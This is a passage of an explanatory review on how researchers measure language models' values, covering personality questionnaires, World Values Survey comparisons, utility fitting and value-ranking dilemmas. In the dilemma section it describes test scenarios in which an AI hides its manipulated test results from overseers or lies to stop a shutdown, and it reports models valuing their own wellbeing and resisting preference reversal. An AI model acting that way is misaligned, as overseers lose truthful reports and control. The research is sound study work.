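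One remedy is to make the model choose between equally flattering statements. Okada and colleagues built a personality questionnaire from 30 pairs of statements, with the two statements in each pair differing in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. The second instruction changed the scores a great deal on ordinary rating scales but much less on matched pairs, where the scores still largely recovered the intended personalities. This shows that matched pairs are harder to fake, but it doesn't show how much a model exaggerates without being asked to.

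Scoring paired choices by counting how often a model picks each trait gives every respondent the same total, so a high count for one trait means lower counts for the others. Researchers therefore can't use the counts to tell whether one model has more of a trait than another. Okada and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting an item response model to the choices.

### Forced and open answers

A questionnaire doesn't let a model answer "it depends". The best-known study of this problem, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), tested ten models from 2023 with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 political statements. The quiz offers four answers to each statement, none of them neutral. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten had used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer.

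Without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave valid answers to only 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Outright refusals were rare, at 6%.

They then increased the pressure, eventually telling the models that someone would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The results can therefore depend on how a model is forced to answer, and some models can't be compared at all.

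Small changes in wording also had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement moved its position on the political map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On 23 of the 62 statements, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. But both models tested this way stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten wordings, so their general direction was more stable than their exact position.

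Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test and mostly disagreed in its writing. The reverse never happened. This suggests that the format made the models more likely to agree or disagree, whatever the topic. The researchers recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, such as "this model argues against the proposition when it writes a blog post".

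These models are now old, and the test measures political opinions. Researchers still disagree about whether forced answers distort results in general. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' survey answers became close to random after researchers corrected for order and label effects, and another that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

### Three ways of scoring the same questions

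Even with the prompt fixed, a researcher can extract a model's answer in several ways. In 2025, Shen and colleagues compared three of these methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in many countries. They tested open models from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads the model's probabilities for the option labels (A, B, C and so on) as the next token, and rescales them to add up to 1.
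- **Sequence perplexity.** The researcher scores the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model, so a lower number means a more likely answer. Each option's probability is 1 divided by its perplexity, rescaled to add up to 1. Two answers with perplexities of 2 and 4 would get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.
- **Generated text.** The model writes ten answers at temperature 1, and the researcher counts how often it picks each option.

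To test robustness, the researchers changed the prompt in ways that should not affect the answer. They used a plain prompt, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the labels, so that "very important" became D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers.

They measured how often the most likely answer changed, which they call the mismatch rate, and how much the whole distribution changed. The distribution can change a lot while the most likely answer stays the same.

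Token probabilities, sequence perplexity and generated text were all sensitive to changes in the prompt style and the answer options. Sequence perplexity was the most stable overall. Generated text was more stable than token probabilities when the options changed in tests of the Llama and Qwen models, but neither was consistently more stable when the prompt style changed. Larger models were more stable with every method, and models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the options. Averaging over several prompts did not remove the effect of the options, so researchers have to vary the options as well as the prompts.

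When answering a multiple-choice question, some models put most of their probability on the letter A with a space before it, which is a different token from A alone. Reading the probability of the wrong token could change the most likely answer on more than half of the questions.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how models rated actions in everyday scenarios, because a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless. They had GPT-4-turbo write scenarios for each question, with two actions that reflected opposite values. In one scenario for a question about the importance of family, a person's spouse suggests that the spouse's elderly parents move in, and the person can either prepare a room or propose a nearby care home. The models rated each action, and the researchers checked whether a model that called family important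 also preferred preparing the room.

The link was weak, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some of the smaller models they were negative or not statistically significant. The highest correlations, about 0.4, came from the generated text of two mid-sized Qwen models. Questionnaires also predict people's choices only weakly, but one might have expected closer agreement here because both measures were ratings that the model gave in answer to a prompt. Some of the weakness may come from scenarios that didn't capture the value they were meant to test, since GPT-4 did most of the checking.

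### How defenders reply

Researchers who use questionnaires know about most of these problems. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed answer options miss much of what a model would write freely, but defends them as a consistent way to compare many models. It limits its conclusions to models' positions on the test.

Another common reply is to average over many versions of the prompt. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options, and varied the topic and the role the model played. For 11 of the models they also varied the language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A questionnaire may therefore be better at ranking models on a value than at measuring how strongly each one favours it.

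Varying the wording and option order is a better use of runs than repeating the same prompt. In an analysis by Žatuchin that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the runs of the same prompt from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. But averaging across versions removes only errors that differ between them. Social desirability bias persisted after paraphrasing and shuffling, so it would remain in the average.

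Reading probabilities instead of sampling avoids the randomness of individual answers, and the results for sequence perplexity support this method. Researchers can't use it on models whose developers withhold the probabilities, including many of the most widely used chatbots. Larger models give steadier answers, so some of the instability found in 2023 and 2024 may have faded. Social desirability bias may not fade, since Salecha and colleagues found more of it in larger and newer models.

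Other researchers have replaced the questionnaire items. *Value Portrait* (2025), for example, selects items for which people's ratings correlate with their scores on established questionnaires. The correlation is good evidence that an item measures a value such as benevolence in people, but a model may give the same rating for a different reason.

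## Comparing a model's answers with human populations

A model's questionnaire score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so some researchers ask which people's answers the model's answers resemble, instead of what the model values. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made this their main question in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They treated models as reflecting the opinions of the people who shaped them, not as having opinions of their own.

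This approach assumes less than a values questionnaire, because the questions need not measure any underlying trait as long as the model and the people answer the same ones. The result always depends on the group chosen for comparison. For example, a model whose answers on gun control match those of Democrats will not also match those of Republicans.

### The World Values Survey

Many of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. Interviewers ask people about subjects such as religion, work, family and politics, and record most answers as numbers. The questions are usually more concrete than those in Schwartz's questionnaires. For example, interviewers ask whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce.

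The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that each country has more than 1,000 respondents and that the questionnaire is available in over 50 languages. An eighth wave began in 2024, but researchers still compare new models with the seventh. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 101 questions derived from it. Differences between a recent model's answers and a country's may therefore partly reflect changes in public opinion since the survey.

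### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The simplest measure compares averages. The researcher rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1, then calculates the mean squared difference (MSD) over *n* questions:

MSD = (1/*n*) Σ (model's average answer − people's average answer)²

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. If P(*a*) is the share of people who choose answer *a*, and Q(*a*) is the model's probability of choosing it, the divergence from human to model answers is:

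KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) × ln [P(*a*) / Q(*a*)]

It is 0 when the distributions are identical, and infinite if people give any answer that the model never gives.

Suppose half of the people answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, while the model always answers 3. Both averages are 3, so the MSD is 0, which looks like perfect agreement. But the model never answers 1 or 5, so the KL divergence is infinite.

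The direction of KL divergence also affects the result. If a model always answers 3, while 40% of people answer 1, 20% answer 3 and 40% answer 5, the divergence from human to model is still infinite. From model to human it is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, because some people give the model's answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) calculates it from model to human, so its figures can't be compared with those from studies that use the other direction.

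Two other measures avoid infinite values. Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 to 1. Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. The table shows all four measures for the example above and for two cases in which everyone answers 5.

| Measure | People split between 1 and 5, model always 3 | People all 5, model always 4 | People all 5, model always 1 |
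|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| KL divergence, human to model | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 1 | 4 |

KL and Jensen–Shannon treat the answers as unordered categories, so they count 4 and 1 as equally far from 5. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason. They turned it into a score that equals 1 for a perfect match:

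alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance / largest possible distance), averaged over questions

This score can favour a model that answers at random. Suppose people choose four ordered options in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that picks at random scores 0.83, while one that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has no clear preference among the options.

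### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They measured the probability that nine models gave each answer letter and compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups resembled the public more closely than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

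Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Answers from OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The most recent of these models, text-davinci-003, usually gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. They matched the most common opinion among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups.

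That certainty may also explain part of its low scores. Its alignment with political moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.822 for ada, an early base model. The example above had a similar gap between always choosing the most popular option and guessing, so the difference does not show that ada reflected moderate opinion better.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to many countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 353 World Values Survey questions with 2,203 from Pew's international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model and measured the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.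 Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more similar to those of Russians.

Asking the model how someone from Russia would respond made its answers more similar to Russians' answers overall, but some became caricatures. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42.1% called it acceptable. The model, answering as a Russian, called it unacceptable 73.9% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time.

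Models contain some accurate information about how countries differ. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similar 43 countries are in models' internal representations and compared this with how similarly people in those countries answer the WVS. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. A model may therefore be able to describe other countries better than its default answers suggest, even if those answers resemble American ones.

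### Whether the answers go together as people's do

Libovický tested how much the result depends on the procedure. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in the US, the UK, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. The abstract gives the number of countries as five, but the results cover six.

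He worded some questions more generally than the survey does, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", so that the models would refuse less often. This makes the comparison less exact, because a person may think family matters in human life but not much in their own.

Libovický had the model give only a number in one version of the prompt and write a step-by-step justification before the number in the other. He also compared greedy decoding with random sampling. Each conversation included all the questions, and he treated it as one respondent.

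When models were prompted in English and their answers were compared with Americans' answers, sampling gave a lower MSD than greedy decoding in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Mistral with step-by-step prompts changed the most. Its MSD was 0.188 with greedy decoding, about four times the difference between the US and Iran (0.046). With sampling it was 0.022, within the range of differences between Western countries. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same model is very unlike Americans or quite like them, depending on the decoding method.

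Step-by-step prompting helped less consistently. Combined with sampling, it brought three of the models closer to American averages but raised EuroLLM's MSD from 0.059 to 0.125. MSD stabilized only after about 100 runs and KL after several hundred, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

Libovický found a correlation between MSD and KL of 0.47 across all the set-ups, or 0.72 when calculated from ranks. He describes it as weak in his abstract, but it is closer to moderate. It varied by model, from 0.28 for LLaMA 3 to 0.83 for Mistral. The KL figures are hard to compare with those of other studies because Libovický does not state the direction of the divergence or how he handled answers that never occurred.

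MSD and KL both look at one question at a time. To measure how answers go together, Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance, which he calculated in three steps:

1. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the answers across people in a country.
2. Do the same across repeated runs of the model.
3. Subtract one table of correlations from the other and calculate the overall size of the difference (the square root of the sum of the squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm).

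For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model's answers could show no such link, or one so strong that every answer favoring a larger role for religion came with one favoring mothers staying at home.

The models mostly made the second mistake. In Mistral's best set-up, its averages were close to those of Americans, but its self-correlation distance from them was 1.62, while the other five countries were only 0.78 to 0.95 from the US. The overall strength of Mistral's correlations was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans. In the same set-up, LLaMA 3 matched the American averages less well, but its pattern of correlations was more realistic, at a distance of 1.29.

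Libovický's conclusion that models are always further from people than countries are from one another holds for the comparisons with the US, but not for all the others. When LLaMA 3 answered in German with step-by-step reasoning, it was 0.89 from the Chinese sample, closer than Americans were (0.92).

These models are old and small by current standards, but later work has found similar problems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

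As a simple statistical baseline, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) creates artificial respondents by drawing each answer separately from the human distribution for that question. These respondents give the best match on individual questions and the worst on correlations between questions, so a good match on one measure is no evidence of a good match on the other.

A second method, called a copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers are correlated. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a copula fitted to other people's answers, without using a language model, scored 0.824 on an overall measure of realism, and a sample of 100 real people scored 0.886. The language models scored between 0.510 and 0.813, and the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from the copula.

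### Placing 106 models among the world's people

Zhang and colleagues converted World Values Survey (WVS) answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values to place people and models in the same space. They included about 95,000 respondents from the survey's seventh wave, 23 closed models and 83 open models.

Each model answered 242 questions, with prompt backgrounds that described a person's situation in four respects: economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and place in a hierarchy. Each respect had five levels, which gave 5⁴ = 625 backgrounds.

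This makes 242 × 625 = 151,250 queries per model, which Zhang and colleagues round to 150,000, and about 16 million for all 106 models. They report a total of 31.8 million, exactly twice 106 × 150,000, and do not explain the difference. They may have counted each query once for direct answers and once for step-by-step reasoning, since they compared the two.

To convert answers into value scores, the researchers asked five language models which of the ten values each question reflected, and took a majority vote. They then rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each value.

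Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five archetypes by the similarity of their scores. The largest, the "Curious Idealist", contains 37.1% of respondents. The smallest, the "Dynamic Challenger", contains 10.5% and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Some of the labels do not fit the published scores. For example, they describe the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, but list its three highest values as power, universalism and conformity.

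Their main finding, which they call "value crystallization", is that advanced models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. A difference in averages accounted for 91.9% of this gap, measured as squared distance. Eleven of 21 representative models also varied less than the population of any country.

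The evidence that more advanced models cluster more tightly is mixed. In the detailed results for 22 models, the closed models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as more advanced, had an average spread of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open models. The closed average appears to leave out Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest spread, at 0.480. Including it would raise the average to about 0.186. Zhang and colleagues argue that the smaller open models differ more from one another, which is different from how much each model varies.

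They also report that most leading models resemble the Dynamic Challenger. This was true of nine of the 12 closed models, six of which were versions of GPT, but only one of the ten open models.

The conversion into Schwartz values is the weakest step. One WVS question is about how important friends are in a person's life. All five labelling models assigned it to stimulation and conformity rather than benevolence, the value that covers the people one is close to. Language models can share the same mistake, so the unanimous vote may not justify the high confidence that Zhang and colleagues place in it. Four of the five labelling models were also among the models tested.

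Wrong labels undermine some conclusions more than others. If a model rates friends at 1.0 and people average 0.8, the gap on that question is 0.2 whichever value the question is assigned to. The finding that models answer differently from people is therefore fairly safe, although the labels affect how differences on separate questions add up or cancel out. But the claim that models resemble people who seek power and stimulation depends directly on the labels.

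Other results cast doubt on that claim. Power was among the three highest values for only one of the 22 models, and the questionnaire studies usually found it near the bottom. A better test would be to give the same people both the WVS questions and one of Schwartz's questionnaires, and check whether the converted scores predict the questionnaire scores.

### What a model's sampled answers stand for

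The finding that models lack human diversity raises a further problem, because human and model answers vary for different reasons. Survey answers vary because they come from different people, whereas a model's answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues vary largely because the researchers changed the background in the prompt. Backgrounds about social norms, for example, significantly shifted eight of the ten values. A wider set of backgrounds could therefore make the same model look more diverse.

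Sampling a model repeatedly without giving it a background doesn't simulate a population of people with lasting opinions. If 60% of people in a country support a policy, interviewers who return a week later will find mostly the same people in favour. But if a model supports the policy in 60% of separate runs at temperature 1, no run corresponds to a lasting supporter. The model's percentage also changes with the temperature, so a comparison with a national survey partly reflects the researchers' choice of temperature.

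*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that many such comparisons assume each sampled answer is like one respondent drawn from a population. It cites evidence against this assumption from Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who found that GPT-3.5 answered several nuanced questions the same way almost every time. Libovický instead treats a whole conversation as one respondent, which is more plausible because earlier answers can influence later ones, as they might in a person. But his simulated respondents were more rigid than real ones.

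Combining many models doesn't create a human-like population. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of various categories, such as vegetables, and counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote. On average, the models' most popular answer got 75% of their votes, while people's most popular answer got 34%. The models' answers were about as varied as an even split among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for people. The questions were about words, not values, but the results show that different models may not provide independent opinions.

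A model could also match a population closely because it memorized survey results, which are published online. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) checked for this by asking three models to report the results of a 2022 US survey. In every run, the models answered that they did not recall them. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model may be unable to report figures that still influence its answers.

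Even a model whose answers perfectly matched a population's would not necessarily make a good chatbot. For example, a model that matched Americans' answers about sex between unmarried adults would call it morally unacceptable in about three conversations out of ten, regardless of who was asking. Santurkar and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to find groups that a model misrepresents, and warn developers against training models simply to raise the scores.

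## Making a model choose between outcomes

A model can rate every value as important on a questionnaire. Researchers can prevent this by making the model choose between two outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and a free kayak. One choice shows little, but researchers can combine thousands of choices into a ranking. The method assumes that valuing something means ranking it consistently against other things.

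The simplest way to build the ranking is to count how often the model picks each outcome. The counts are fair only if every outcome faces similar alternatives, because a kayak compared only with disasters will win every time. Comparing every pair of outcomes solves this but takes many questions, since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Researchers therefore usually ask about a sample of pairs and fit a statistical model that estimates a utility for every outcome.

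### The Thurstonian model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which they would prefer. The model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, swapped the order of the outcomes and pooled the answers.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a method that goes back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks A whenever A's draw is higher than B's, so:

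P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If μA = 1, μB = 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(1), or about 0.84. If both variances are 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. The variances therefore allow for partly inconsistent choices.

Researchers can also test the formula's predictions against new choices. Suppose a third outcome, C, has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick B over C 84% of the time and A over C about 98% of the time. If it picked A over C only 60% of the time, these utilities would fit its choices poorly.

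The fitting procedure starts with a random set of pairs of outcomes. It then repeatedly selects pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, because the model's answers about those pairs are the most informative. Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to every mean would change nothing.

### Completeness, transitivity and fit

Economists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive before describing them with a utility function. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the chooser instead prefers C to A, the preferences form a cycle, and it is impossible to assign each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome in every pair has the higher one.

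Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 500 outcomes ranging from an asteroid impact to becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They measured completeness by how decisively a model chose and how consistent its choices were when the wording changed. Both increased with the model's general ability, as measured by MMLU, a knowledge test. This measure of completeness is imperfect because the definition allows a chooser to be indifferent between two outcomes.

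To measure transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the choices formed a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

Goodness of fit, the share of choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly in pairs left out of the fitting, also rose with ability. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it identified the outcome the model picked more often. This tests the order of the utilities more than the size of the gaps between them. In the example above, predicting that the model prefers A to C would still count as correct if the model picked A only 60% of the time.

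A separate test used lotteries to check whether the sizes of the gaps between utilities were meaningful. If receiving $100 has a utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. The average error in such predictions was smaller for more capable models. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking based on single-letter answers also held to some extent for free answers.

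GPT-5.1, a more recent model, also makes consistent choices. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the same method to it, using 144 short descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave. He collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs. The choices were transitive in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three descriptions, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the preferences.

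The design made some of this order easy to achieve. Autenrieth started from 48 educational principles and wrote three descriptions for each: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that violated it. About 67% of the pairs combined descriptions of different types. If a model always preferred the better type, a ranking based only on type, with random guesses for pairs of the same type, would be right about 84% of the time. The fit of 92.79% is about 9 percentage points higher, a smaller gain than the figure alone suggests.

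### Exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities to calculate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. They varied the number of units, *N*, of each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Two quantities have equal value if their curves give them the same utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. The researchers also found that its choices placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

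These ratios attracted attention because nobody would have found them by asking GPT-4o directly. But a ratio doesn't show how strong a preference is. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is:

exchange rate = e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*)

A gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* gives an exchange rate of ten to one when *a* = 1, but a gap of only 0.23 gives the same rate when *a* = 0.1. If the variances are again 0.5 and the choice is between one life in each country, the model would pick the favoured country 99% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. The second model only slightly prefers one country, but it also barely distinguishes one life from ten. Reporting the choice probabilities alongside the exchange rates would distinguish the two cases.

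The utilities of more capable models were more similar to one another, which the researchers suggest is due to overlapping training data. More capable models also gave lower utilities to gaining power by force and to futures in which someone had reversed the models' current preferences.

### Why orderly choices do not show goals

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". There is good evidence that the models' choices are orderly, but a program can make orderly choices without having goals. For example, a program that always picked the description with fewer letters would almost never produce a cycle, and a utility function would predict its choices nearly perfectly. A language model could similarly rank outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound.

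The same utilities also predicted answers to the lotteries and open questions, which makes such simple explanations less likely. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued some situations as a means to others, such as working hard because it makes promotion more likely. The utilities of more capable models followed this pattern when the probabilities were realistic but not when they were reversed. This suggests that the rankings draw on knowledge of how the world works. All of these tests measure what a model writes about hypothetical outcomes, not whether it puts more effort into getting outcomes with high fitted utilities.

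### Order effects and forced answers

When two outcomes are close in value, a model often picks the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter labels. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. In their example, GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

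Pooling the answers from the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the researchers found that this improved the fit across many models. Removing a simple bias towards a letter would also improve the fit, so the improvement doesn't show that the models use the letter to communicate indifference. The example with the car is better evidence that the letter decides the answer mainly when the options are close.

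Pooling can also hide weak preferences. Suppose a model prefers the car with log-odds of 1, so it would pick the car 73% of the time without any bias. If a preference for the letter A adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, the model would pick the car 99% of the time when it is A and 5% of the time when it is B. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. If researchers can read the probabilities, they can average the log-odds instead and recover the original value of 1.

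A more basic objection is that the models could not answer "neither". *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated part of the study with an option to express indifference, and the preferences between countries did not replicate. Mahajan and colleagues similarly found that many models rate abstract values as equal when the test allows it.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices across many pairs favor one side. On this view, a neutral option lets the model repeat the answer it learned in training, that all lives are equal, without removing the underlying preference. They also report that utilities stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and long passages of unrelated computer code. However, all of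 these checks still forced the model to choose, so they don't answer the objection from Khan and colleagues.

Both results could be correct. A model may have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose, and the exchange-rate formula can turn that into a large ratio. This preference would matter much more in a system that has to allocate a scarce treatment than in a chatbot that can reply that the two lives count equally.

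### Ranking values through dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the values a model favours, which utilities for kayaks and elections do not directly show. Its method, LitmusValues, covers 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, drawn from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. Models face dilemmas from a companion dataset, AIRiskDilemmas.

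To build the dataset, the researchers started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI behaviour, such as whether the model would lie to stop someone shutting down another AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed scenarios, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of the scenarios. In one, an AI has been manipulating its test results, but shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model has to decide whether to hide the manipulation in its report.

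Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values that support each action. If a model reports the truth, truthfulness wins against the values behind the other action, such as protection. The researchers convert these wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that value A beats value B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

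A value rated 200 points above another should therefore win 76% of the time. The formula works much like the Thurstonian one, except that it ranks values and doesn't give each one its own variance.

Chiu and colleagues tested more than 20 models. Privacy ranked first or second for all the leading models, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. The models differed more on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one scenario, a student's essay contains a coded request for help with problems at home, and the AI has been told to grade only the technique. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report the concern, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

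The context affects how a model ranks values. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, both ranked privacy fourteenth out of 16, but in the dilemmas both ranked it first. The correlation between each model's two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, correlations of this size could be due to chance, so each model's two rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

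Chiu and colleagues also report that the rankings from dilemmas were more consistent than those from the direct question. For Claude, an index of agreement was 0.76 between dilemma rankings from five settings, such as healthcare and education, and 0.55 between rankings from five wordings of the direct question. But the first test varied the setting and the second varied the wording, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more reliable.

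A value's rating also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. If privacy usually conflicts with minor conveniences and care usually conflicts with serious dangers, privacy will win more often even if the model gives both the same weight. And because each action can have several supporting values, a value can rise in the ranking by appearing alongside a stronger one. Two people rated how well the labeled values supported the actions in 150 dilemmas, and the average was 4.25 out of 5. This shows that the labels are reasonable, but it doesn't show which value decided the model's choice.

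The researchers hoped to use value rankings as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. In the dilemmas, actions associated with truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power than other actions. Actions associated with care were about twice as likely to violate someone's privacy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risks, so these associations may come partly from how it labels actions.

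A better test used HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations, compared with about one expected by chance. But many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

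### Separating beliefs from preferences

A model's choice in a dilemma depends on its predictions as well as its values. It may decide not to report the student's essay because it puts privacy first or because it judges that the student is probably safe, and a plain ranking doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's beliefs from its preferences by using two questions about the same medical case. In one, the model gives the probability that the patient has the disease. In the other, it chooses whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then calculate which penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals would best explain the model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

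Leaving deferral aside, a decision-maker who minimises expected cost diagnoses the disease when its probability exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing a patient is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that makes the diagnosis after stating a probability of 30% is acting as if missed cases are worse than false alarms. The same diagnosis at a stated probability of 90% would reveal very little about how the model weighs the two errors.

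Yamin and colleagues tested two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with a fixed weighting of errors. None of the models could accurately describe the weights its own decisions implied, and they also had difficulty adopting weights that the researchers specified. For a hospital, asking a model how it weighs missed cases against false alarms is therefore a poor substitute for calculating this from the model's decisions. The calculation assumes that the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it states, although asking for those probabilities in other ways did not change the results much.

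### Testing a model as an economic chooser

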